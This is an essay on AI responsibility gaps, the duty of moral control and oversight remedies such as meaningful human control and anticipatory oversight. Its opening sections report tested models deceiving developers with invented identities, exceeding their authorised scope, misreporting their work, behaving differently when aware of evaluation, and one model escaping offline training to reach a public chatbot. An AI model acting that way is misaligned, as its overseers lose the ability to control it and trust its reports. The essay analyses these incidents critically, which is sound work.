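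Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, since it may think that nothing real is at stake. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers in AISI's simulations. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI counts these actions as failures to follow instructions, even if Astra recognised the simulation. That seems right, because an agent that ignores its limits whenever it thinks a situation is artificial will sometimes mistake a real situation for an artificial one.

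### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The public had not yet used the model. In the tests, it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

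The company did not need to show that the model would certainly cause harm, and a decision to hold a model back can rest on fewer tests than a decision to release it. Suppose a developer will accept one overstep in 1,000 tasks. Two oversteps in 100 randomly chosen tasks would be strong evidence that a model exceeds this limit, since a model at the limit would overstep that often only about 0.5% of the time. To show that a model is within the limit, the developer would need about 3,000 tasks without an overstep.

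Outsiders can't check OpenAI's decision in this way. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name them. Without the tests, the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether another model would have passed. It is also unclear how much of the decision the tests explain, because OpenAI had just had a summer of incidents and its chief executive had joined calls for slower development.

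The company also gave up a more persistent agent by not releasing the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to become lazy when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. A persistent agent is both useful and risky because it keeps looking for a way forward when the permitted ways have failed. The new model might have looked simply better in tests that measured only completed tasks.

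Keeping a model from the public doesn't protect anyone from what other models do during development. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train offline, reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in how the system looked up internet addresses. According to Mint, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

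OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its safety summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This is close to one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. The summary doesn't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1, so the problem may be much milder in the newer model. Still, the summary suggests that OpenAI's bar for release allowed at least one kind of inaccurate reporting to become more common.

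GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi points out that this makes their similar scores less reassuring. He concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, but the scores alone can't establish that, because a model may notice more tests and still behave the same in all of them.

OpenAI has relied on precautions as well as test results. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. This can limit the damage from a gap that every test has missed, but it only helps during training, and customers will want agents that can go online.

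## The duty of moral control and four ways to meet it

Cutting a model off from the internet limits what it can do to other people, but doesn't improve its response to moral reasons. A developer could instead leave the connection in place and try to build a model that responds better to those reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept both as ways to meet the duty of moral control, the duty to make sure that an agent has the control it needs.

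### A duty about other duties

Their first argument for this duty is that control gaps expose people to unacceptable risk and tend to lead to accidents for which someone is to blame. It is therefore wrong for such gaps to exist, and someone ought to avoid or close them.

A second argument explains what kind of duty this is, using a principle that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks credit to the philosopher Robert Goodin: someone who has an obligation should make sure they are in a position to fulfil it. A surgeon who has to operate at eight in the morning should sleep the night before, because otherwise she may be unable to operate well. Her duty to sleep is second-order, since it exists for the sake of her duty to operate well. She can also breach the duty to sleep without breaching the other, as she would if she stayed up all night and the patient then cancelled.

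The duty of moral control has the same structure. Heeding a patient's refusal is a first-order duty, and making sure that whoever handles the orders can heed it is a second-order duty. The company fails in the second-order duty on the day it starts using its agent, even at a branch that never receives a refusal.

A human pharmacist has both duties herself, but a minimal agent can't owe anybody anything, although Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write of first-order obligations that the artificial agent has. It seems better to say that the company has a duty to its patients to heed their refusals, and that it keeps this duty when it gives the work to a machine. Goodin's principle then applies to the company. Because it chose to fulfil its duty through the agent, it should make sure the agent can do the job.

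Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a similar duty in aviation. Airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft, and a pilot normally defers to these systems in an emergency. Before he flies, he should check, or have someone else check, whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips this check and then cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because he skipped it.

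But no pilot can inspect everything himself. He relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, who each have a second-order duty to put him in a position to fly safely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make the pilot's check unduly difficult. For the pharmacy, the developers should therefore state clearly which fields the agent reads, because a manager would not find this out by watching it approve ordinary orders.

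### Dividing the duty among enablers

The duty falls on the designers, manufacturers and regulators whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention, and also on the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The deployer matters a great deal because it chooses the agent's tasks, permissions and supervision.

When several parties divide the duty, each can do something useful without anyone making sure that the agent can do its job. Suppose the designers write in the manual that the agent reads only coded fields. The manufacturer tests it on coded fields, and it passes. The pharmacy company assumes that a tested product can handle refusals, and the regulator looks only at how often patients get the wrong drug. At least one of them has to check that their combined efforts are enough for the agent to do its job. The deployer is usually the best placed to check, since it can see both the agent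 and the orders.

Enablers may also wait for one another. The developers might not add a rule about refusals until the company records refusals in a coded field, while the company won't change its records until the developers add the rule. Goodin's *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) argues that in joint tasks like this, other people's unwillingness to play their part may excuse you from playing yours, but only if you would have done so had they been willing. People who are all unwilling therefore can't excuse one another. Even a company that was willing all along could still do something alone, such as taking the agent off automatic renewals.

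### Raising the control that the agent has

An agent has a control gap when it has less control than it needs, so enablers can either increase its control or reduce how much it needs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two ways of doing each.

The most ambitious way is to make the agent a moral agent. The philosopher Christian List proposes allowing artificial agents to operate in high-stakes settings only if they can be held responsible. For machines, he would accept legal representatives who can be held responsible instead. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that appointing a representative establishes who is responsible for the machine but doesn't improve its control. If the pharmacy company appointed a lawyer to take responsibility for its agent, the agent would ignore just as many refusals.

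Nobody knows how to turn the pharmacy agent into a moral agent, and moral agency alone would not be enough. Even a conscientious agent would approve the same 100 orders a year if it could see only coded fields, because it would never learn of the refusals. A moral agent might also know what it ought to do and fail to do it. In a footnote, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks ask whether a machine with full moral agency could suffer from weakness of will or have a bad will.

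This remedy is more practical for organisations, which already contain moral agents but often lack a structure that brings the relevant facts to the person who can act on them. If the staff who answer the pharmacy's phones write refusals in a notebook that the renewals team never opens, the company can fix this by having the phone staff report refusals directly to the renewals team.

The other way to raise control is to help a minimal agent emulate it better. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would do this mainly through meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define by two necessary conditions:

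- Tracking. The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have, and its actions can be traced back to that understanding.

A system can satisfy one condition without the other. If a developer knows that the agent ignores refusals, the system may satisfy tracing but still fails tracking. If nobody at the company or the developer has noticed the problem, it fails both.

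Meaningful human control requires more than involving a person. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in the decision but has almost no control over it. Suppose the company asks one pharmacist to approve all 2 million orders. If she works 1,700 hours a year, she has about three seconds for each. If she sees only the one order in 20 that carries a note, she has about a minute for each, which is enough time to read it.

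*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) adopts a rule that explains what is wrong with the three-second job. A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. The pharmacist has the authority to cancel any order, but she isn't able to find the refusals she missed. The company would probably hold her responsible for them anyway, so she would be there mainly to take the blame.

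Even the one-minute job is hard to do well for long, because people's attention drifts when they watch for rare events. Only one note in 1,000 contains a refusal, so she would see one about every two working days.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Their two conditions are therefore not enough to close a control gap, because the people in control also have to respond to the right reasons.

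### Lowering the control that the agent needs

The remaining remedies make the agent less dangerous without making it more sensitive to reasons. One is safety engineering, which surrounds the agent with barriers. Proactive barriers prevent an unwanted event, and reactive ones limit its effects. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's example of a proactive barrier is software that caps the financial risks an employee can take, and their example of a reactive one is a backup generator.

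The pharmacy company could use one barrier of each kind. A lock could stop any order with a note and ask the patient to phone. Packets could also wait a day before they leave, while the patient gets a text message that lets her cancel. Suppose the lock catches 95% of refusals, because the other 5% are in an older part of the record, and 60% of the remaining patients cancel when they get the message. The number of ignored refusals then falls from 100 a year to

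100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2.

This multiplication is valid only if the message works as well for the patients the lock misses as for everyone else. If the five patients whose refusals are in the older records are all care-home residents without mobile phones, the message reaches none of them and five packets still go out.

The lock also can't distinguish a refusal from a request to leave the parcel with a neighbour, so catching 95 refusals would require about 100,000 patients a year to phone. A system that understood the notes would spare nearly all of them the call.

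Social control is the other way to reduce how much control an agent needs, by limiting where and how people may use the agent. The law can impose these limits, or an industry can impose them on itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of an online casino that needs a certificate from a security testing company.

Suppose a regulator allows the pharmacy agent to handle only orders that patients have just requested. These make up 1.2 million of the 2 million orders but contain only 5 of the 100 refusals. Pharmacists take back the 800,000 automatic renewals, which contain the other 95. At the error rates assumed earlier, the results for a year would be:

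| | Wrong drug sent | Refusals ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 40 | 100 |
| Agent handles only fresh requests | 104 | about 15 |
| Agent handles everything except orders with notes | 48 | 10 |

The restriction prevents about 85 ignored refusals, but it causes 64 more wrong-drug errors because the pharmacists are worse than the agent at picking drugs. Passing only the orders with notes to a pharmacist leads to fewer of both. A restriction should therefore match the agent's weakness as closely as possible, which requires knowing what the weakness is.

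A pharmacist who reads the notes can count as either kind of remedy, depending on whether she is part of the system, but in both cases the agent on its own is as insensitive as before.

### When the setting changes

Each of the four remedies can stop working because of a change that looks unrelated to safety:

| Remedy | At the pharmacy | A change that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The agent understands why refusals matter | A new record system hides the notes from it |
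| Meaningful human control | A pharmacist reads every note | The number of notes grows tenfold, and she is still alone |
| Safety barriers | A lock stops orders with notes | New software stores refusals in another field |
| Restricted use | The agent handles only fresh requests | The company adds automatic renewals |

Barriers and restrictions are the most likely to fail completely. They leave the agent's insensitivity unchanged, so once they are gone, it ignores every refusal it receives. An agent that reads notes well, by contrast, would keep at least part of that ability at a new branch.

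But an ability can also depend on the setting in a way nobody notices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had some. If most of the pharmacy's recorded refusals came from one care home, an agent trained on them might learn to recognise the home's name, and so do well there and badly everywhere else.

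For this reason, enablers have to keep meeting the duty. The company needs someone to recheck the agent whenever its tasks, records or supervisors change.

### A morally bounded operating domain

Designers can keep track of such limits by writing them down in advance. Engineers who build automated cars already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. Outside this domain, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a moral version, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a person can injure someone with a hammer, but that is not an acceptable use of it.

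An order with a refusal is inside the pharmacy agent's technical domain, since the agent processes it without trouble, but outside its moral domain. A technical specification alone would not reveal the problem.

Engineers can keep a machine inside its domain with geofencing, which keeps a drone out of certain areas, or flight envelope protection, which prevents a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect these limits to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and much of what matters can't be measured. They conclude that people, not the machine, should decide when to depart from the limits, and that people may decide not to use the machine at all.

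An agent's domain is even harder to define when the agent does many kinds of tasks. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, ask who would decide how large a personal assistant's domain is and what duties apply in it. They imagine an assistant that negotiates a job contract. If it pursues only its user's immediate gain, it may accept a job that pays well but leads nowhere. If everyone's assistant bargains greedily, some people will end up much worse off. But if the assistant also has to consider other people's welfare, it becomes less useful to its user, who could then disown a bad result by saying that the assistant was serving the greater good.

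An assistant can even be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control. In another of their examples, an assistant leaves flights out of a traveller's options because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. The traveller doesn't control that system, though someone else may well do so.

Kuilman and colleagues wrote about products that companies had described only vaguely, so their doubts may partly reflect how little anyone could say about those products in 2025. The difficulty is probably smaller for an agent with one job. The pharmacy company could list most of the relevant duties in an afternoon, and it would learn of several more by spending a day with its pharmacists.

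### Anticipatory oversight

The anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues proposed in 2026 is meant for agents with broader jobs. A supervisor who approves every action loses the benefit of having an agent, while one who only reviews the totals may notice a harmful pattern too late. They therefore want her to do much of her work before the agent acts, by writing what they call a normative agenda. In the case of the research leader whose agent handles her correspondence, it could contain:

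- purposes, such as answering routine mail and arranging meetings
- boundaries on what the agent may do, such as never sending out unpublished manuscripts
- considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her commitment to her students
- escalation triggers, which are conditions for handing a decision back to her, such as an unfamiliar kind of request.

The proposal combines several of the four remedies. Its purposes and considerations are meant to raise the control the agent emulates, while its boundaries and triggers mostly lower the control it needs.

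The leader can't think of everything at the start. Baum and colleagues imagine a week in which the agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose slots to journalists and collaborators who booked earlier. Suppose the agent turns down 12 of 15 students and 5 of 25 other people. Its overall refusal rate of about 43% looks unremarkable, and no single refusal is a mistake, but the leader would be dismayed to learn that she had seen only three students. When she inspects the week's decisions, she realises that she never told the agent how much supervision matters to her. She adds this to the agenda, runs the agent again, and inspects the new results.

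The process can fail at four points:

- Specification fails if she leaves out something that her role requires, as she did with the students.
- Translation fails if the system can't put a sound agenda into a form that the agent can use. For example, it might turn "students come first unless a deadline is close" into a rule that accepts every email containing the word "student".
- Compliance fails if the agent has a usable agenda and acts against it.
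- Inspection fails if nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda, either through carelessness or because the system's records are unreadable.

These distinctions help decide who has to act. Specification is the supervisor's job, translation and compliance are mainly the provider's, and either party can cause a failure of inspection. At the pharmacy, if nobody told the agent to heed refusals, specification failed. If the company did give this instruction but the software could not connect it to the free-text notes, translation failed, and rewriting the instruction would not help.

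These requirements may create an illusion of control. A company could produce a long agenda, regular inspection reports and a list of revisions without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this objection. They think their requirements make such a pretence easier to recognise but can't prevent it.

An inspector could look for it in two fairly simple ways. She could change one item in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, and she could ask when an inspection last led to a revision. If hundreds of inspections have led to none, either the first agenda was exceptionally good or nobody is reading the records. But an outsider usually can't run the first check, and a company that knows about the second can make trivial revisions to pass it.

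The proposal also demands a lot of the supervisor's time, as Baum and colleagues admit. If the correspondence agent handled 30 items an hour, it would get through 1,200 in a 40-hour week, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take her ten hours. She would need a tool that sorts the decisions by type of correspondent, and its designer would have to guess which types matter.

Baum and colleagues therefore conclude that people should postpone using high-risk agents if effective oversight requires their scheme and current systems can't support it. They think the evidence suggests that current systems fall short, citing a study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make deployed agents misbehave. The study found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. It shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary work.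 This gives deployers good reason to test for these failures before relying on an agent, but weaker support for postponing the use of every high-risk agent.

### Legal duties before harm

Some laws require precautions of this kind whether or not anyone has been hurt. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that a new law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

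Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight, which Baum and colleagues explain means that the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. If the Act classed the pharmacy agent as high-risk, the basic version would probably violate this article from its first day in use, because nobody takes part in its approvals. The company could not defend itself by pointing out that no refusal had arrived yet.

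The Act also divides the duty among enablers. The provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, has to make oversight possible. Under Article 26, the deployer has to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A provider that never mentioned the unread notes would make the deployer's task nearly impossible.

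The amount of oversight needed depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda written in advance can help satisfy Article 14, but they leave open whether using an agent without adequate anticipatory oversight would break the law. Writing an agenda might also count as a "substantial modification" of the system, which would make the deployer a provider and add a provider's duties to its own. That might discourage companies from writing careful agendas.

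## Blame for a gap, with and without harm

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that enablers can deserve blame before an agent has harmed anyone, just as a company can break a law on human oversight before any harm occurs. Enablers who leave an agent with a control gap have failed in their duty of moral control, and in principle they are directly to blame for that failure. If the gap later causes an accident, they are also indirectly to blame for it.

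### Direct and indirect blame

Someone is indirectly to blame for an event if she had no direct control over it but could and should have prevented it earlier. For example, a drunk driver who can't brake in time could have left his car at the pub. When an artificial agent does harm, the earlier failure is usually someone else's. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare this to sabotage. A man who tampers with his neighbour's car may well be indirectly responsible for the crash, even though his neighbour was driving.

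Suppose the pharmacy's managers skipped a review of old orders that would have shown that refusals arrive as free text. They are directly to blame for the gap from the day they start the agent. If a patient then takes tablets she had refused and dies from them, the managers are indirectly to blame for her death.

The same idea explains why an organisation's staff can be blameless when the organisation does harm. If managers leave a hospital ward so short of supplies that the nurses make mistakes, the shortage excuses the nurses, and the managers are to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the combination of blameless operators and blameworthy enablers as a sign that the organisation has a control gap, though they accept that the sign is fallible. One malicious manager who gives the nurses a false instruction would produce the same combination in an otherwise well-run hospital.

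### Two firms and one death

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, ship identical copies of the pharmacy agent to two pharmacies. Both firms skipped the same test for the same bad reason. Each copy ignores 100 refusals a year, and each ignored refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the patient. The chance of at least one death in a year is then

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

at each pharmacy. In March a man dies because of Ash's agent. Nobody dies because of Birch's, and by the end of the year both firms have repaired the flaw.

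Both firms are to blame for the gap, but only Ash is to blame for a death. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguished the scope of responsibility from its degree. By that distinction, Ash is to blame for more things than Birch, but may not be to blame to a greater degree.

Philosophers speak of moral luck when the praise or blame someone deserves depends on factors beyond her control. The term comes from a pair of papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Nagel distinguished four kinds, and each could affect firms like these:

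| Kind of luck | An example |
|---|---|
| In results | A man dies because of Ash's agent and nobody dies because of Birch's |
| In circumstances | A third firm, just as careless, lost the contract and shipped nothing |
| In constitution | Birch's chief engineer has an impatient temperament that she did not choose |
| In causes | Events before anyone at Ash was born led to the decision to skip the test |

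The case for blaming Ash and Birch equally starts from the control principle, which allows blame only for what is within a person's control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Neither Ash nor Birch controlled which patients would refuse their tablets or how those patients' bodies would react. Both firms controlled whether to run the test, and they made the same choice.

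A defender of equal blame still has to explain why Ash seems worse. One explanation is that a death is usually evidence of carelessness. Suppose an inspector knows that half of all firms are careful and have a 1% chance of causing a death in a year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. If all she knows about a firm is that its agent killed someone, the probability that the firm was careless rises from 50% to 91%. If nobody died, the probability falls only to about 48%. She would be right to suspect Ash more than Birch until she learns that both firms skipped the same test. After that, the death is no further evidence of carelessness.

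Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) fit this explanation. When participants compared a lucky and an unlucky agent, the great majority found them equally blameworthy. When each participant judged only one case, the outcome affected blame, apparently because those who read about a harm thought harm had been more likely. Judgements about punishment depended more on outcomes than judgements about blame did.

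If luck in results makes no difference to blame, it is hard to see why luck in circumstances should. Equal blame would then seem to extend, awkwardly, to the third firm, which was just as careless as the other two. Zimmerman accepted this consequence, holding that someone who would freely have done the same wrong can be equally blameworthy even if there is nothing he is to blame for. Nagel feared that subtracting every kind of luck would leave almost nothing to judge.

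Control gaps suggest a less drastic place to stop. Ash and Birch exposed patients to the same risk, while the third firm exposed nobody. The duty of moral control is about such risks, so the third firm has not breached it. This explains why someone could treat Ash and Birch alike without condemning every firm that might have behaved as they did. It doesn't refute Nagel, because the third firm was still lucky to lose the contract.

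### What a death changes

Even if Ash and Birch are equally to blame, Ash has new duties to the dead man's family. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel "agent-regret", which differs from a bystander's sorrow because he ran over the child himself. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), cites philosophers who find it "callous" or "appalling" for such a driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. If a blameless driver owes the family something, a careless firm presumably owes its victim's family at least as much.

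Ash may also owe the family money. A defender of equal blame can treat this as a debt rather than a heavier punishment. She could also use David Lewis's comparison of harsher punishment for successful crimes to a lottery in which equally guilty people run the same risk. If the compensation for a death is £1 million, each firm had a 10% chance of owing it when it shipped the agent, which is an expected bill of £100,000. Only Ash had to pay, but the arrangement treated the two firms alike when they made their choice.

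The family may resent Ash in a way they can't resent Birch, since Birch's agent did not kill anyone they loved. Birch's customers may well be angry about the risk they faced. These responses differ because the people have different complaints, not necessarily because Ash is more to blame.

Moral luck also affects whether there can be partial responsibility gaps, where the available blame seems too small for the disaster. Suppose ten people each make a slight mistake, and together these sink a ferry. If more deaths mean that more blame is due, ten small amounts of blame may fall short. But if blame depends only on how badly each person behaved, there is no shortfall, however many people drown. So anyone who believes in partial gaps needs a reason to think that the size of the harm affects the total blame due.

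### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that a full responsibility gap is impossible. Their argument has the following steps, slightly reworded:

1. Blame is fitting for something that an artificial agent did.
2. There is no human whom anyone can blame for it.
3. Whenever blame is fitting, people have a reason to attribute it.
4. People can have a reason to attribute blame only if attributing it is possible.
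5. So, whenever blame is fitting, attributing it is possible.
6. So, steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

Steps 1 and 2 are the two clauses of the definition of a responsibility gap. Steps 3 and 4 are the premises that are supposed to make those clauses incompatible.

The last step does not quite follow for companies. If a company is a moral agent and all its members have excuses, people can blame the company, so step 5 holds although no human is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe this as a gap that blaming the company would close. The argument needs another premise, that the artificial agent can't itself be blamed, which is true of minimal agents.

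They defend step 3 by using "fitting" in a sense they take to be inherently connected to reasons. Other philosophers separate fittingness from reasons. A joke at a funeral can be funny, and so fit for amusement, even though everyone present has good reason not to laugh. This example isn't decisive, because the mourners may have some reason to laugh and a much stronger one not to.

A more serious difficulty is that blame needs a target. When a self-driving car kills a cyclist, "blame is fitting" could mean either of two things:

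- Some person deserves blame for the death. This contradicts step 2 immediately, so steps 3 and 4 do no work.
- The death is the sort of event for which someone would normally deserve blame. This is compatible with step 2, but it gives nobody a reason to blame anyone in particular, so step 3 fails.

Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap is close to the second reading. He says a gap exists when a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would be responsible. These three conditions can all hold at once, so anyone who rejects such gaps has to explain why the comparison with a human doesn't matter.

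Step 4 relies on the principle that reason implies can, which Bart Streumer has defended. He argued that if people could have reasons to do the impossible, they would have reasons to travel back in time and prevent the Crusades.

One could object that the argument uses "can" in two senses. A grieving family can blame an innocent engineer, but they can't do so fairly. If step 4 is about mere ability, it does not conflict with step 2, which is about whether anyone deserves the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that people only ever had a reason to blame someone fairly. If nobody is at fault, fair blame is impossible in the ordinary sense, just as nobody can find the winning ticket in a lottery that has none.

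Some reasons also seem to outlast the opportunity to act on them. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we did not act on in time becomes a reason to do the next-best thing. A father who failed to take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Perhaps a reason to blame someone could similarly become a reason to give the family an explanation.

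Streumer could say that this is a new reason and that the old one is gone. Kiener thinks it doesn't matter for his purposes which description is right, since the driver should do the same thing next either way. If so, the people behind the machine could still have something to do even if the argument against the two-clause definition succeeds.

### Why gaps seem to exist

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also try to explain why responsibility gaps seem so plausible. Their "no-blame point" is that a bad or even wrong action need not be blameworthy, because there may be a justification, excuse or exemption. People who forget this conclude too quickly that someone deserves blame for a death.

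The philosopher David Copp considers a corporate wrong for which every member has an excuse or justification. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the company must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this inference is a mistake. They reply that a company might respond only to prudential reasons, which would exempt it from blame. A strong feeling that somebody deserves blame would not give the company the ability to respond to moral reasons.

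Someone may be to blame for an earlier failure that enabled a harm (indirect blame) even when nobody is directly to blame for the harm itself. These people are usually far from the accident, so they are easy to overlook. For example, a safety officer who failed to fit a guard may be in another building when the machine injures a worker.

This point also helps answer the fear that responsibility gaps give people a loophole. Pettit worried that individuals could use a company to escape blame, and a European expert committee on human rights and automated systems had a similar worry about Big Tech. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who deliberately arranges for an artificial agent to do wrong is indirectly to blame for the result, because they tried to use the loophole.

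The reply is convincing about schemers, but many firms just avoid finding out what their agents do. Such a firm is still to blame if it should have checked. But outsiders may not be able to prove this, especially if the firm kept few records. The firm could then escape blame in practice even though there is no responsibility gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks warn against deciding how much blame is due by imagining a human in the machine's place, which they call the anthropomorphic mistake. Sparrow, for example, pointed out that a human who did what the autonomous weapon in his example did would immediately face a war-crimes charge. Christian List worried that the responsibility that can be assigned to humans for a machine's action might not match what a person would bear for the same action.

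Comparing a minimal agent to a young child leads to a different conclusion. If a toddler pulls a lamp onto a baby, people ask whether a parent should have been watching or should have moved the lamp. They don't work out how much blame an adult would deserve for doing the same thing and then look for someone to bear that amount.

Humans may also be an unreliable standard of comparison. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that humans have very similar trouble knowing and controlling what they do. Vallor and Vierkant therefore call the usual focus on knowledge and control in debates about AI a red herring. If they are right, the contrast between an opaque machine and a fully self-aware human is misleading even before anyone asks about blame.

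### A gap that nobody could have known about

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a control gap in an artificial agent "will be due to a failure on the part of its enablers". This claim is hardest to defend when careful enablers could not have found the flaw. In the case of the self-driving cars whose sensors slowly fail in sea air, suppose the maker ran every test that competent engineers would have run, the regulator checked the results, and the first sign of trouble was a cyclist's death.

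If risk depends on the evidence that people could have had, the cars posed an acceptable risk until the first crash, so they had no control gap before then. This reading is consistent with the claim about enablers' failure, but it implies that cars with failing sensors had all the control they needed.

If risk depends on how the cars would have behaved near the sea, the cars had a control gap all along, but the enablers did not cause it through any culpable failure. One could still say that the enablers failed in their duty, since the cars lacked the control they should have had, and then excuse them because they could not have known. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks claim that enablers are to blame "in principle", which allows for such an excuse.

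The old problem may then recur with the enablers. Philosophers first asked who is to blame for what the car did, and the answer was to look at the enablers. If every enabler has an excuse, someone who thought blame was fitting for the cyclist's death will still think so but have nobody to blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can give the same reply at the new level. If the designers, manufacturer and regulator all have sound excuses, blame is not fitting and the death was an accident. This seems right, and it prevents the regress. But they can't also hold that every gap comes from a culpable failure, at least if a gap depends on how the agent would in fact behave. They could drop that claim without losing much, because the duty to repair the cars doesn't depend on who was at fault.

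Some philosophers would deny that the maker is blameless. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) considers a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. He chose to activate it and could foresee that an autonomous system might make some error, so he meets the conditions of control and foresight.

Knowing in general that an activity can kill is not enough for blame. Every careful driver knows this about driving and still chooses to drive, yet the driver blinded by the sun on a bend is not to blame. Blame depends on whether the risk a person could foresee was too high. It may have been too high for the weapon, but it was not for the sea-air cars.

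*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* starts from Holly Smith's idea of a benighting act, in which someone culpably worsens her own ability to know. A radiologist who adopts an opaque diagnostic system gives up some insight into how it reaches its conclusions. If she rejects it, she keeps the ordinary blind spots of human judgement. The paper concludes that she will be culpably ignorant of something either way.

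Ignorance hardly seems culpable if a person's only alternative was to be ignorant of something else. The idea of culpable ignorance fits better when another option would have left the person less ignorant. If the car maker had turned down a cheap sensor log that would have recorded the corrosion, its ignorance would not excuse it.

A faultless gap also differs from a risk that the enablers knew about and reasonably accepted. In Da Silva's version of Matthias's lung-cancer detector example, the detector meets legal safety and efficacy standards and is meant for places without expert doctors. If the only alternative is no diagnosis, its false alarms may be an acceptable risk, and then there is no gap to explain. The sea-air cars are a harder case because nobody would have accepted their risk if they had known about it.

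In practice, a gap that is no one's fault rarely stays that way. Suppose the maker normally sees one unexplained crash a year. If such crashes were independent, it would see four or more in a year only about 2% of the time. After a fourth crash in one year, it should at least look for a common cause. If it leaves the cars on coastal roads without investigating, it is to blame for leaving the gap open and, indirectly, for the crashes that follow.

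### Answering without fault

The dead cyclist's family can't fairly blame the maker for the first crash, but they may still have a claim to an answer. Kiener defends a kind of responsibility that he calls strict moral answerability. People are answerable for something when others can intelligibly ask them for the reasons behind what they did. He thinks two facts are enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

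- She caused it or contributed to it.
- She had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Williams's lorry driver is not at fault, but he is answerable because he hit the child and because every driver has to guard against hitting people. His answer can be as short as telling the parents that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this answer even if they already know he took due care, because refusing to give it would treat their child's death as no concern of his.

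Strict answerability requires the driver to answer even if they were careful, but evidence of care can be a good answer that lets them avoid blame. Strict liability, by contrast, is a legal rule that can make people pay or face punishment even if they were careful.

Kiener's view differs from the usual one. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so he does not think the lorry driver is answerable for the accident. Kiener's argument is an inference to the best explanation, and he doesn't claim it settles the matter. Someone could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but call this decency instead of responsibility.

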